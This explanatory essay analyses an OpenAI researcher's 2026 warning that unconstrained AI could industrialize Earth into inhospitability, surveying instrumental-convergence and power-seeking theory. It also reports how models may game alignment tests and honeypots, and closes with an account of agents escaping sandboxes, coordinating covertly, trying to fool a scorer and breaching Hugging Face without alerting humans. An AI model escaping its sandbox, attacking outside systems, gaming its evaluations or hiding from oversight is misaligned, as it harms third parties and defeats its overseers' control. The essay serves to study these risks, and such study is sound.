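# An OpenAI researcher's warning that AI-driven runaway industrialization could make Earth inhospitable

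## What Daniel Selsam wrote in September 2026

On Monday 14 September 2026, Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, published an essay titled *Personal Statement on AI Risk*. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and is one of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models. Selsam warned that researchers are losing the ability to find out how these models would behave if nobody could restrain them. He thought that unrestrained models would probably do something extreme and destroy humanity, and he guessed that the extreme thing would be industrial growth that leaves the planet unfit for people. The technology site Gizmodo covered the essay the next day in Webb Wright's *‘Runaway Industrialization’ Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns* (2026), which took its headline from that guess.

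Selsam was writing about language models, which learn from an enormous amount of text to predict how a text continues. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write software and solve problems. An agent is a model that takes actions over many steps, such as running programs, with little human direction. A swarm is many copies of a model that work at once and can communicate. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its developers intend; a misaligned system pursues something else. Wright defines alignment more broadly, to include human values and interests as well as instructions, but the narrower sense is enough for Selsam's argument, which depends on models having goals that no developer intended.

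### The author and the occasion

Selsam says he has worked on AI for over fifteen years. He did early work at MIT on probabilistic programming languages, in which a programmer describes uncertain quantities and the computer infers their likely values from data. At Microsoft Research he was an early developer of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof. He then did a PhD at Stanford, where he says he demonstrated one of the first instances of neural networks learning to reason.

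Public records fit this account. The Mathematics Genealogy Project's entry for Daniel Selsam lists a 2019 Stanford doctorate, supervised by Percy Liang and David Dill, with a dissertation on neural networks and the satisfiability problem. Solving that problem means deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The computer science bibliography dblp lists several papers he wrote with Leonardo de Moura, the creator of Lean.

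Selsam joined OpenAI almost five years before he wrote the statement. He worked there on training models to reason better in their chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers. More recently, he worked on getting more competence out of less data in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. He therefore knows first-hand how a frontier lab makes its models more capable, though none of this work was alignment research as such. He wrote the statement in his own name, not the company's.

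Selsam's warning was one of several from frontier-lab researchers within about a week. The weekend before he wrote, Dario Amodei, the head of the rival lab Anthropic, had published an essay calling for the frontier labs to slow down. Wright reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported it, and that the US and Chinese governments dismissed it. Anthropic had also promised independent evaluators the same level of access as its employees, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI on 12 September, according to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

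Selsam opens by welcoming the labs' proposals for third-party oversight and for coordination at home and abroad, but objects that "merely pacing the frontier more carefully" will not limit the long-term risk enough. He thinks the public conversation has missed a point about situational awareness, which is a model's knowledge of what it is, where it runs and who is watching. A model need not be conscious to have it, but must be able to pick up such facts and act on them. If models can tell when people are watching or controlling them, researchers can observe only how they behave under those conditions. Selsam concludes that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would act without human constraint.

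OpenAI, his employer, accepts at least the start of this reasoning. On a research page, it acknowledges that models seem to grow more situationally aware as they become more capable, and that their awareness of being tested has already influenced some results of behavioral alignment tests. Better test design might reduce that influence, but Selsam goes much further than OpenAI and expects the results to lose nearly all their value.

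### What he grants to the skeptics

Before making his case, Selsam concedes that "AI" is a suitcase word that people use to hype or confuse. He also says that techniques once called AI have repeatedly matured into ordinary, bounded and plainly harmless technologies, while people began using the name for newer, more mysterious approaches. He had expected the same to happen with language models.

Selsam still thinks AI models are far inferior to people in important respects. They need an extraordinary amount of data to become competent, so if intelligence means how efficiently a system turns experience into competence, he writes, they lag very far behind humans. They are also frozen once training ends and learn only superficially after that, which he compares to anterograde amnesia, a condition in which a patient cannot form new lasting memories. He says critics have a point that the models'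 rising scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) may partly reflect how poorly researchers can simulate the novel and hostile situations of real life.

What changed is that he no longer thinks these defects limit the danger by much. However wasteful the training, and however poor the memory afterwards, a model's ability to steer the world can keep rising quickly. As a piece of logic this seems right. Data efficiency describes what it costs to produce a competent system, and a lab that can pay the cost gets the competence anyway. But the point only removes a reason for comfort. It gives no positive reason to expect the ability to keep growing, and for that Selsam turns to the way AI research itself is changing. (His own recent work, as it happens, goes into reducing the first of the defects he lists.)

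### Better models and faster research

Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI systems helping to build more capable successors, which in turn help more. Selsam describes a modest version of this, "some degree of positive feedback loop". He writes that AI has sped up coding dramatically but has done much less to ease other research bottlenecks, such as designing and interpreting ambiguous experiments, deciding what to scale up and when, and waiting for large experiments to finish. He sees no clear trend to extrapolate yet for any of these bottlenecks.

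OpenAI took a similar position that month. "Fully autonomous RSI [recursive self-improvement] is not happening today," the company wrote in a post quoted in Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* (2026). It added that nobody should pursue fully autonomous RSI until it can be done safely. Selsam's argument does not depend on full autonomy, because a loop that still includes people can speed up progress if each improved model makes the next improvement easier to find.

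He gives two reasons for expecting that. First, current models make it possible to improve future models in ways that did not exist until recently. They can try a very wide range of approaches at small scale and analyze huge amounts of data. They can also apply mathematics to statistics and optimization problems at a level he compares to the Millennium Prize problems, seven questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each in 2000. Second, AI research is mostly a well-defined game in which researchers pick a few proxy metrics, numbers that stand in for the ability they care about, and try to improve them. The proxies are imperfect, but in his experience most gains on them have turned into substantial gains in the resulting models' abilities.

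From this he infers "a real possibility" of another dramatic improvement within a few years, perhaps faster than the already high historical pace, though he allows that returns may diminish instead. He is well placed to judge the track record behind this inference, but an outsider can only partly check it. The inference also fits a little awkwardly with his earlier admission about benchmarks, because if high scores partly reflect tests that are too tame, researchers might raise scores without a matching increase in real power. Selsam's answer, in effect, is that the gains have carried over so far.

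### The argument in two premises

The center of the statement is a conditional claim. If language models reach the point where they can shape the world unconstrained by human will, Selsam writes, they will probably do something extreme and destroy humanity in the process. He supports it with what he calls a trivial two-line version of an argument that others have set out more fully:

1. An empirical premise: models, and swarms of them, spontaneously develop unintended goals as a consequence of training, and often do extreme things to achieve them.
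2. A logical premise: the ability to overpower humanity would open up many new and undesirable options for achieving those goals.

Selsam concludes that if a powerful model realizes that humans no longer constrain it, people "should not be at all confident" that it will stay within the bounds they intended.

The argument depends almost entirely on its empirical premise. The logical premise is close to a truism, since anything that gains power gains options, some of which other people will dislike. Whether a model would take those options depends on what it is pursuing and how far it tends to go, and the empirical premise has to establish both. Someone who thinks that models merely carry out instructions badly, or that better training removes their stranger behavior, will reject the empirical premise and therefore the argument.

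Selsam's conclusion from the two premises, that there can be no confidence that a system will behave, is also weaker than the claim he uses them to support, that it will probably destroy humanity. The stronger claim requires showing that a large share of the goals a model might end up with would leave no room for people if the model pursued them without restraint. The older theory of instrumental goals (things such as energy or computing power that are worth having for almost any purpose) is an attempt to show this. Selsam says only that stronger and more refined versions of the argument exist elsewhere.

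### The sentence about industrialization

The sentence that made the news comes directly after the two premises. In it, Selsam first says that exactly what an unconstrained model would do is "impossible to predict". But to the extent that the model's reason for being is to solve incredibly hard problems and manage massive engineering projects, he thinks "a good guess" is that, once unchained, it would bring about "runaway industrialization that makes the planet inhospitable to humans".

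Selsam's guess applies only if a model has escaped human constraint and its purpose is technical work on a huge scale. He says nobody can predict what would happen then, but he offers an inhospitable Earth as a good guess. The sentence gives no date, numerical probability or mechanism. The planet might become unlivable through heat, through poisoned air and water, or because machines had taken the land and sunlight that people need. "Inhospitable" applies to humans, and machines might do well on such a planet.

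Gizmodo's headline is shorter: "'Runaway Industrialization' Could Make Earth Inhospitable, OpenAI Researcher Warns". Selsam was warning about industry that does not exist yet and would come into being only after people had lost control of the systems building it. The headline omits that condition, which makes the danger sound closer than he does. Someone who read only the headline could think he meant existing industry, perhaps the electricity use, water use and pollution of today's data centers. But "could" is milder than his belief that humanity would probably not survive losing control. Below the headline, Wright quotes Selsam's sentence nearly whole, including the disclaimer, so only the headline distorts the warning.

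Wright also says the idea is old and compares it to the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom described more than two decades ago. In it, a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips turns first the Earth and then parts of space into paperclip factories. In both scenarios, factories crowd out people without any malice from the machines. But unlike Bostrom's machine, which has exactly the absurd goal its makers gave it, Selsam's models end up with goals that nobody gave them while doing work that people badly want done.

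Selsam guesses that an unchained model would behave much as it did in its old job, but he doesn't immediately explain why it would if training produces unintended goals. A later remark suggests an answer. He writes that agents showed odd tendencies that "merely correlated with rewards during training". A model rewarded for completing engineering projects might well develop tendencies that track engineering success, such as a drive to acquire materials, energy and capacity, without the limits that its developers took for granted. On this reading, industrialization is a reasonable first guess about systems trained to build things, but would be a poor one about a model trained mostly to hold conversations.

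### Why good behavior would stop reassuring anyone

Selsam writes that even if everyone on Earth agreed that AI systems must never reach such power, preventing this would still be a hard coordination problem, though not an impossible one. He worries that people will not agree, because the models will likely convince them that everything is fine.

He expects this to happen in several ways at once. Developers will invent proxy metrics for alignment, and scores will climb as they have on every other benchmark. Researchers will build honeypots, staged situations in which a model seems to have a chance to misbehave unobserved, and the models will recognize the trick and behave well. The models will also read the safety protocols, the deployment requirements and the code they run in, so they will have a good idea of what they can get away with. They will talk well about human values and ethics,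 and argue persuasively that people should trust them with power. Wright sums this up as models getting better at deceiving people, but that is only part of it. Selsam's first point doesn't depend on deception, because if developers keep selecting models that look aligned, later models will look aligned whether or not they are.

Selsam trusts proxy metrics when they measure ability and distrusts them when they measure alignment. This difference can be defended, though it may seem like a double standard. A model can behave well during a test whether or not it would do so afterwards, but it cannot fake a proof of a theorem, because the proof can be checked.

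Elementary probability makes the point more precise. A good result on an alignment test should change one's opinion according to the rule

odds after the test = odds before the test × P(good result | aligned) ÷ P(good result | misaligned)

where the odds are those of the model being aligned. Suppose that an aligned model always passes. If a misaligned model would pass one time in five, a pass multiplies the odds by five. If the misaligned model usually spots the test and passes 95 times in a hundred, a pass multiplies them by about 1.05, which is next to nothing. (The numbers are only for illustration.) A failure stays informative in both cases. This is why Selsam can dismiss what he calls a possible "ocean of future evidence" of good behavior and still count the bad behavior already on record. The price is that his first premise becomes very hard to refute by watching what models do. How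 much this should bother a reader depends on how often models really do see through tests, which is something researchers can measure. Selsam himself wavers on how far things have gone. Near the start he says flatly that future experiments will show almost nothing new, while here he writes that models "may already be" at the highest level of capability at which such evidence deserves trust.

Selsam cites a recent wave of rogue agent swarms as evidence already available. The best-known case is the July 2026 cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, which OpenAI's own agents carried out. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) describes how the agents communicated and collaborated with one another before the attack. Skeptics attribute such episodes to poor programming or lax security. The Breakthrough Journal's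 *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, an essay by two longtime critics of environmental doomsaying, acknowledges that the agents broke instructions and covered up cheating, but finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

Selsam agrees with the skeptics that basic measures could have prevented the attacks. But he argues that even someone who knew every mistake in advance would not have predicted how the agents would misbehave, which included sacrificing themselves for the collective. Individual copies cared about more than their own nominal reward. Fixing the reward signals and the security might stop similar attacks, but "one does not actually get what one trains for". Volition matters less to this argument than the skeptics suppose. His premise requires training to produce persistent aims that nobody chose, and a system could have those without anything worth calling a will.

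Selsam reports that many AI researchers accept that the hard version of the alignment problem is unsolved, and generally believe that better future models will help solve it. His last worry is that models may already be near the point of systematically biasing their advice on alignment. They might do so because of internal preferences about how a human supervisor will react or how developers will train future models, or for some more obscure reason.

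He presents this as a fear rather than a finding, and it depends on the first premise, since a model without unintended preferences would have no such reason to slant its advice. If the premise holds, the problem is serious because slanted advice need not contain an error that a reviewer could catch. A model could repeatedly recommend one reasonable experiment over another. Only researchers who understood the work well enough to have chosen differently would notice, and Selsam thinks human researchers are losing both the ability and the will to take true ownership of research that models drive.

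## Why an AI built to solve problems might industrialize without limit

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, Selsam argues in a few sentences that an AI's unintended goals could make Earth inhospitable, but he doesn't spell out the steps in between. Spelling them out shows where someone could reasonably disagree with him.

His logical premise, that the ability to overpower humanity would open up new options, is easy to put formally. Let A be the set of things a model can do while people can still stop it, and let B be everything it could do if they could not. B contains all of A and more. If U measures how well an outcome serves the model's goals, then

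best U available in B ≥ best U available in A

The sign allows for equality. A model that can already get everything it is after gains nothing from the extra options, and a model that would gain something may still not take them. To reach runaway industrialization, the argument needs something like this:

1. Training gives models goals that nobody intended, and they often go to extremes to achieve them.
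2. Overpowering humanity would open up new options for achieving those goals.
3. Some of the goals reach beyond the task at hand, so that the state of the world outside the task, or after it, still matters to them.
4. The model would take the new options, and not merely have them.
5. More matter and energy keep serving the goals, however much of both the model already has.
6. Therefore an unconstrained model would keep building.

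Selsam states only the claims about unintended goals and new options. His remark about extremes lends some support to the claim that a model would take the options, though a model that cheats to pass a test has not thereby shown that it would take over a planet to pass it. The added claims also have to hold together. If the goals reach beyond the task with a probability of 80 percent, and each later addition has the same probability given the ones before it, all three hold with a probability of 51 percent. At 60 percent each, the figure is 22 percent. (Selsam attaches "probably" to the destruction of humanity and only "a good guess" to industrialization, so he may have other routes to the same end in mind.)

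### Goals that serve other goals

The argument that matter and energy would remain useful for almost any goal predates today's language models. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2008) began with the example of a chess-playing robot. He argued that, without special precautions, even this robot would resist being turned off, try to break into other machines and copy itself, and try to acquire resources without regard for anyone's safety.

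Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, explained the reasoning. He assumed a chess robot that maximizes expected utility. The robot scores every possible outcome by games won against good players, weights each score by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. An unplugged robot wins no games, so preventing the unplugging raises the total. More computing power helps the robot search for good moves, and money buys chess books and tutors, so it has a reason to break into computers and rob banks, and its scoring penalizes neither.

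Omohundro called such tendencies drives, meaning that they operate unless something in the system explicitly opposes them. He sorted them into self-protection, acquiring resources, using resources efficiently, and self-improvement. His account also gives a reason for speed, since a system that gets resources sooner can use them for longer and can keep others from getting them first. He expected such systems to develop new energy sources too, including solar and fusion power. If he is right, fast industrial growth would be useful to a very wide range of systems, whatever their goals.

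Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the idea its standard form. His instrumental convergence thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. If that is right, a system won't necessarily become wise or modest as it becomes more intelligent. Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people file a tax return to avoid trouble, not because they feel an urge to, and a model could likewise have good reason to build power stations without feeling any urge to build them.

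Bostrom also argued that a machine with no rivals and no interest in status would still not settle for a modest amount of hardware, because mature technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything useful, including faster thinking, longer operation, backup copies and defenses. Getting more resources would also take less effort, since building one spacecraft that copies itself could be enough to reach a large part of the universe. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use outside resources to plan better and to guard what it had.

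He attached conditions that popular versions of the argument tend to leave out. Expansion may not benefit an agent that lacks efficient ways of getting resources or turning them into useful infrastructure, or that faces competitors of similar power. In Selsam's scenario, people are no longer an obstacle, but an AI would still need efficient technology to expand, and several competing AI systems might hold one another back.

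Instrumental goals explain how Selsam can call an unconstrained model's behavior impossible to predict and then offer a prediction. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) compares the situation to playing against a very strong chess program. A weak player can predict with great confidence who will win, even without being able to predict the program's next move. Likewise, someone might have no idea how a powerful system would do its work and still expect it to end up with a lot of energy and machinery.

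### When extra factories help

Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, suggested that an AI trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers that could search through proofs more efficiently. This sounds absurd for a task with a definite end, and a small calculation shows how absurd it actually is.

Suppose operators ask an AI to prove one theorem, and its chance of success with R data centers is 1 − e^(−R). That chance is 63 percent with one data center, 95 percent with three, and 99.3 percent with five. Suppose also that the AI's objective subtracts a fraction c of the value of a proof for each data center it builds. Building more then raises its expected score until e^(−R) falls to c, at R = ln(1/c).

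The AI might instead have an open-ended goal, such as proving as many theorems as possible. If theorems get steadily harder to find, so that total value grows like the logarithm of R, the AI should stop expanding at R = 1/c. If each new data center is worth as much to the AI as the last, and more than it costs, the AI should never stop expanding. These formulas are only illustrative.

| Cost of one more data center (c) | Prove one theorem | Prove ever more theorems, with falling returns | Prove ever more theorems, with steady returns |
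|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | about 5 | 100 | no limit |
| 0.0001 | about 9 | 10,000 | no limit |
| 0.000001 | about 14 | 1,000,000 | no limit |
| 0 | no limit | no limit | no limit |

A bounded goal greatly limits how much the AI builds, as long as building costs it something. If construction becomes ten thousand times cheaper, an AI with a bounded goal goes from building about five data centers to about fourteen, while one with an open-ended goal and falling returns goes from a hundred to a million.

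Bostrom illustrates the point in the bottom row with an agent whose final goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could still use extra resources to check that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, then check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but if nothing else would serve the goal better, the agent keeps checking and acquiring more resources to do so.

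An AI that cares only about the proof has no reason to mind a data center's electricity bill, which its operators pay. The risk that they will catch it and shut it down before it finishes does give it a reason to hold back, but only while people can still interfere. A finite task is therefore not enough to keep such a system small. The system must also put some weight on expense, effort or staying within its instructions, even when nobody can force it to.

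In an engineering project, a deadline limits what is worth building. Suppose an AI has to complete a dam within five years. Building a cement works first may speed things up if it takes two years, but not if it takes six. Once the dam is finished, the AI's only reason to build more is the endless checking. If its goal is instead to keep raising the output of an industrial network, it has no final deadline, so a new factory is never too late to be useful, and each factory can help build the next. Selsam's "massive engineering projects" could be of either sort. His guess requires that training give a model a goal something like expanding the network, even if its operators only ever asked it to build dams.

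Developers might avoid the problem by building AI systems that carry out any plan that passes a threshold instead of looking for the best one. The economist Herbert Simon proposed something like this in 1956 and called it satisficing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares doubt that this is safe, because a satisficer could reliably pass the threshold by building a second, more powerful agent that does maximize. Their objection shows that a satisficer could choose a dangerous plan, but not that it would. A satisficer that started with ordinary plans requiring few resources might never reach a dangerous one.

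### Where the paperclip comparison holds

Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has an open-ended goal by definition. He uses the example briefly, twice, in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003). He first uses it to argue that artificial minds need not have humanlike motives, since a superintelligence could have a goal as arbitrary as making paperclips and would resist any attempt to change it. He later describes it as the accidental result of a well-meaning team of programmers making a big mistake in designing the goal system.

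Wright compares the paperclip maximizer with Selsam's warning and writes that the machine judges humanity, with its foibles and inefficiencies, to be an obstacle. Bostrom did not describe such a judgment in his 2003 passage. According to LessWrong's wiki entry on the paperclip maximizer, people die as a side effect because the machine consumes resources they need to survive. Bostrom came a little closer to Wright's version in 2012, when he noted that humans might be threats to such an agent and are certainly physical resources. The comparison with Selsam's warning is a good one if the deaths are understood as a side effect.

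The two cases differ in where the goal comes from, since nobody chose the goals that worry Selsam. Developers do not write a top-level goal into a language model. They adjust billions of numbers until its behavior improves, and then have to infer from that behavior what it is pursuing. This rules out the remedy Bostrom recommended, which was for designers to give a superintelligence an explicit goal structure with friendliness at the top. He argued that a system built this way would have no reason to abandon its friendliness later.

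Accidental goals also make Selsam's conclusion harder to reach. Bostrom could stipulate one goal with no upper limit, but a trained model might have many goals, including some that are weak, limited to one conversation, or in conflict with others. Unlimited industrial growth might not help achieve any of them.

### What the theorems prove about most goals

If nobody knows which goals training will produce, researchers can still ask what most possible goals have in common. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Instrumental convergence* gives transporting matter and energy efficiently as an example of something a superintelligence would do under a great many goals. Mathematicians and computer scientists have tried to turn this intuition into theorems.

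The best-known results are in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021), by Alexander Turner and colleagues. The paper studies Markov decision processes, simple models in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions and receives a reward that depends on the state. Suppose an agent can go left, to a single end state in which someone has switched it off, or right, to a room from which it can reach any of three other end states. If the rewards of the four end states are drawn at random, without favoring any of them, the best one is on the right three times out of four. An optimal agent will therefore usually go right, even though nobody rewarded it for staying switched on.

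The theorems generalize this kind of counting to any reward function. If one side of a choice includes a copy of every option on the other side, plus others, then at least as many of the ways to shuffle the rewards among states favor the larger side as the smaller. "Power" in these results means roughly how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible rewards. It measures the options an agent keeps open, and a large stock of machinery is only one way of having options.

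The result depends heavily on the assumptions that the agent sees the state of its world and acts optimally in it, and that every way of shuffling the rewards counts equally. The mathematics doesn't show that training a neural network produces an optimal agent, or that it gives different goals a roughly equal chance of emerging.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares model resources more directly. They divide a universe into regions, let the agent spend and gain resources in each, and add up how much it values each region's final state. They then ask what the agent will do in a region it is indifferent to, which in their intended application is the one where humans live. They call a series of actions a "cheap lunch" if it returns any resources it uses and yields extra, as a solar panel eventually produces more energy than went into making it. If those extra resources let the agent achieve more elsewhere,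 every optimal strategy involves taking them.

A further theorem allows the agent to care somewhat about the region. Suppose that the best and worst states of that region differ in value by Δ. The agent still takes its resources whenever

value gained elsewhere > Δ

so a little concern protects the region only against small temptations. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say frankly that the theorems are not mathematically difficult, and that they may have little bearing on what real, limited algorithms find to do. What the theorems do establish is who has to explain what. Anyone who expects a powerful maximizer to leave a region alone must point either to something it values there or to a cost of taking the resources that exceeds the gain.

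The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow disputes the claim that most goals would give an AI reason to acquire resources. In his work on "instrumental divergence," he imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires and uses decision theory to work out which choices it would probably make. He finds that the agent would be biased toward choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and allow more choices later. But he finds no better than even odds that it would favor its own survival, its own cognitive improvement, new technology, or the acquisition of resources. More resources help satisfy some desires and hinder others, and there is no reason to expect random selection to favor the first kind.

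Gallow's negative result depends on which decisions his model includes. Instrumental convergence is a claim about getting into a better position to act later. A model leaves out the situation in dispute if the agent chooses only once, or if no available action resembles stockpiling something for later use. The bias he finds toward keeping choices open is also close to what Turner and colleagues call power. The disagreement is then about whether energy and factories keep choices open in the real world. They usually do, though they can also provoke opposition and take effort to maintain.

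Gallow's work does more to weaken the idea that counting possible goals can show how likely a catastrophe is. Developers do not choose goals at random. LessWrong's *Basic AI drives*, another wiki entry, lists using as few resources as possible among the rare goals that would limit an AI's growth. Such a goal may be rare among all conceivable goals but common among trained models if developers reward using few resources. Training could equally have the opposite effect if a company trains models to finish huge projects and rewards them for output, since this selects for goals much closer to a drive to industrialize than random choice would.

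### Would a trained model take the options?

Some critics doubt that trained models have the kind of goals this argument requires. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* argues that training adjusts a model to predict text, answer questions and follow instructions, not to survive, so there is no basic pressure on it to persist or to gather resources for itself. This does not fully answer Omohundro, because nobody selected his chess robot for survival either. It protects itself because it cannot win games while unplugged. But the objection does weaken the claim that a model's goals extend beyond its task, since a system that applies its intelligence only when asked, and then stops, has no use for a factory afterward.

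Another hope is that any unintended goals models have will take few resources to satisfy. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* gives the example of an AI that wants a grader to score its behavior highly. Developers could grant this with almost no resources, and the essay recommends that they do so as long as they don't catch the AI behaving dangerously. This kind of desire belongs in the table's one-theorem column because a small amount of machinery satisfies it almost completely.

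Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, reply that a collection of preferences is much harder to satisfy than a single one. If an AI has a huge mix of preferences, at least one is likely to be open-ended, which makes the whole mix impossible to satisfy fully. The AI could always use more matter and energy to get a little more of what it wants, or to get it a little more reliably. For example, if each of 50 independent preferences has a 5 percent chance of being open-ended, there is a 92 percent chance that at least one of them is, compared with 5 percent for an AI with a single preference.

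Joe Carlsmith wrote *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* in November 2025, shortly before joining Anthropic. He shares much of the worry, but he sees no strong argument in the book that AIs will have many diverse and alien motives, and he notes that a model fixed on some odd version of reward would not fit that description. More importantly, he argues that a motive can make taking over attractive in one respect without being strong enough to decide what the AI does.

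Carlsmith breaks an AI's decision about whether to go rogue into four parts. The first is ambition, or how much the AI wants the power that going rogue would bring. The other three weigh against going rogue: the AI's satisfaction with its best non-rogue option, its inhibition (how averse it is to the particular things it would have to do), and its aversion to the consequences of a failed attempt. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares treat takeover as having almost no downside for the AI, so that even slight ambition is enough to make it go rogue. Their view corresponds to the bottom row of the table.

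Carlsmith also doubts that trained models must be as alien as the book supposes. Their first stage of training gives them human concepts such as honesty and helpfulness very early, and fairly simple techniques have produced good behavior that carries over reasonably well to new situations. When he wrote, before the agent attacks of 2026, models that misbehaved had mostly done so for recognizable ends, such as completing a task or being helpful, though he warned that this could change fast. Even human-like motives would offer little reassurance about industry, because humans industrialized most of the planet and, as Bostrom observes, routinely pursue far more resources than their basic needs require.

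Developers may make AIs ambitious on purpose, because customers want AIs that tenaciously pursue results over long periods. Carlsmith takes this possibility more seriously than ambition arising by accident in training. Such AIs would fit Selsam's picture of models that run massive engineering projects. But Carlsmith points out that these customers want results over years and have little commercial reason to want an AI that cares about the whole future of the universe. An AI might also pursue a distant result only because its instructions call for it, much as a conscientious employee pursues a sales target, and stop when the instructions change.

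The reassurance in Carlsmith's essay depends largely on keeping AIs in situations where takeover is difficult, and he is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability. Selsam's claim is about more capable models that people can no longer restrain. The risk of failure would do little to deter such a model, leaving only contentment with what it has and an aversion to the acts themselves to hold it back. Carlsmith himself says it is extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to reject power.

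Inhibitions against specific acts are particularly weak at limiting industrial growth. Carlsmith discusses an old worry that an AI which refuses certain acts, but still pursues a large objective, will find a similar route that its refusals don't cover. Building a power station is ordinary work, not an obvious thing to refuse like lying or stealing, and a model could build ten thousand of them without doing anything that looks like an attack on humanity. The most important inhibition would be against continuing after people have told the AI to stop, and it would have to hold even when they could no longer force the AI to stop.

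## Incidents in which AI agents acted against their developers' wishes

In 2026, AI agents at several companies broke into computer systems that nobody had told them to attack. Selsam's first premise is that training gives models unintended goals that they often go to extremes to achieve. It rests mainly on these incidents, especially the July attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI, Hugging Face and three outside researchers have published accounts of that attack that settle most of the dates and numbers on which press reports disagree. For example, Homeland Security News Wire's *Artificial Altruism* puts the break-out in late July, when OpenAI disclosed it, but the intrusion ran from 11 to 13 July.

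### The attack on Hugging Face

The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. As Willison (2026) explains, researchers at UC Berkeley and three other institutions designed it to measure whether a model can turn a reported software flaw into a working attack. A model passes by retrieving a "flag", a piece of data held in the target system. OpenAI wanted to measure its models' full capabilities, so it ran them without the safeguards it applies for customers. It intended each agent to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer with no direct internet access.

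OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the attack to an unreleased research model that the company had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model of comparable scale, played a smaller part. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) attributes about 95 percent of the attack to the research model and 5 percent to GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and OpenAI let them work on its premises for six days.

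The trouble had started two months earlier, in a training run on 8 May. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent's task in that run depended on online files it could not reach. The agent tried and failed to reach the internet through an internal server that supplies software packages. On 12 May an agent in a similar position left a note on the same server asking whether anyone had a missing file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet.

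An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to the improvised message board, but they advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 4 July the agents' traffic knocked the server out. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July. The leaders responsible for incident response still did not know how much the agents were communicating.

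The new tests launched tens of thousands of agents. On 8 July an agent that had concluded its task was impossible started another message board with a request for help. Within three hours 53 agents had posted more than a thousand messages. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had used the board, and about 700 of them had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. Some press accounts give only the 1,200 figure.

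Impossible tasks led agents to use the board. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed there, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. Submitting those flags would have earned them full marks. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. They spent days looking for ways to fool this check, which OpenAI had not built.

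Agents targeted Hugging Face to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might contain clues about the scoring. On 10 July an agent found Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and shared them. The next day agents used these credentials and previously unknown security flaws to run their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. They eventually ran commands on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data. When Hugging Face first announced the intrusion, in *Security incident disclosure* (2026), it had found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts.

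OpenAI was slow to realize that its own agents were responsible. Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July without knowing whose model had done it. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July because agents were by then taking administrator control of a research cluster inside the company. On 20 July investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. It now estimates that its chain-of-thought monitoring software would have raised an alert more than a day before the breach if it had been running on these tests.

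### What the agents wrote to one another

OpenAI gave Wijk and colleagues the contents of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. The board held over 70,000 messages and files from the days the investigators studied. Agents had divided up the work, agreed on words for claiming a job or vetoing a plan, and set up personal mailboxes. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began signing messages cryptographically. One agent with an unusually large budget (the amount of computation it could still use) sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had received work that originated with that agent.

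The agents' organization was messy. They overwrote each other's files, ignored requests to pause, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky proposal before going ahead.

Many agents wrote in their chains of thought that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but this seldom stopped them. Of the 533 agents active on the board during the main phase of the attack, more than 90 percent joined it. A few declined, and one vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset, saying it would be social engineering. The agent that had proposed the plan dropped it. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, but none did.

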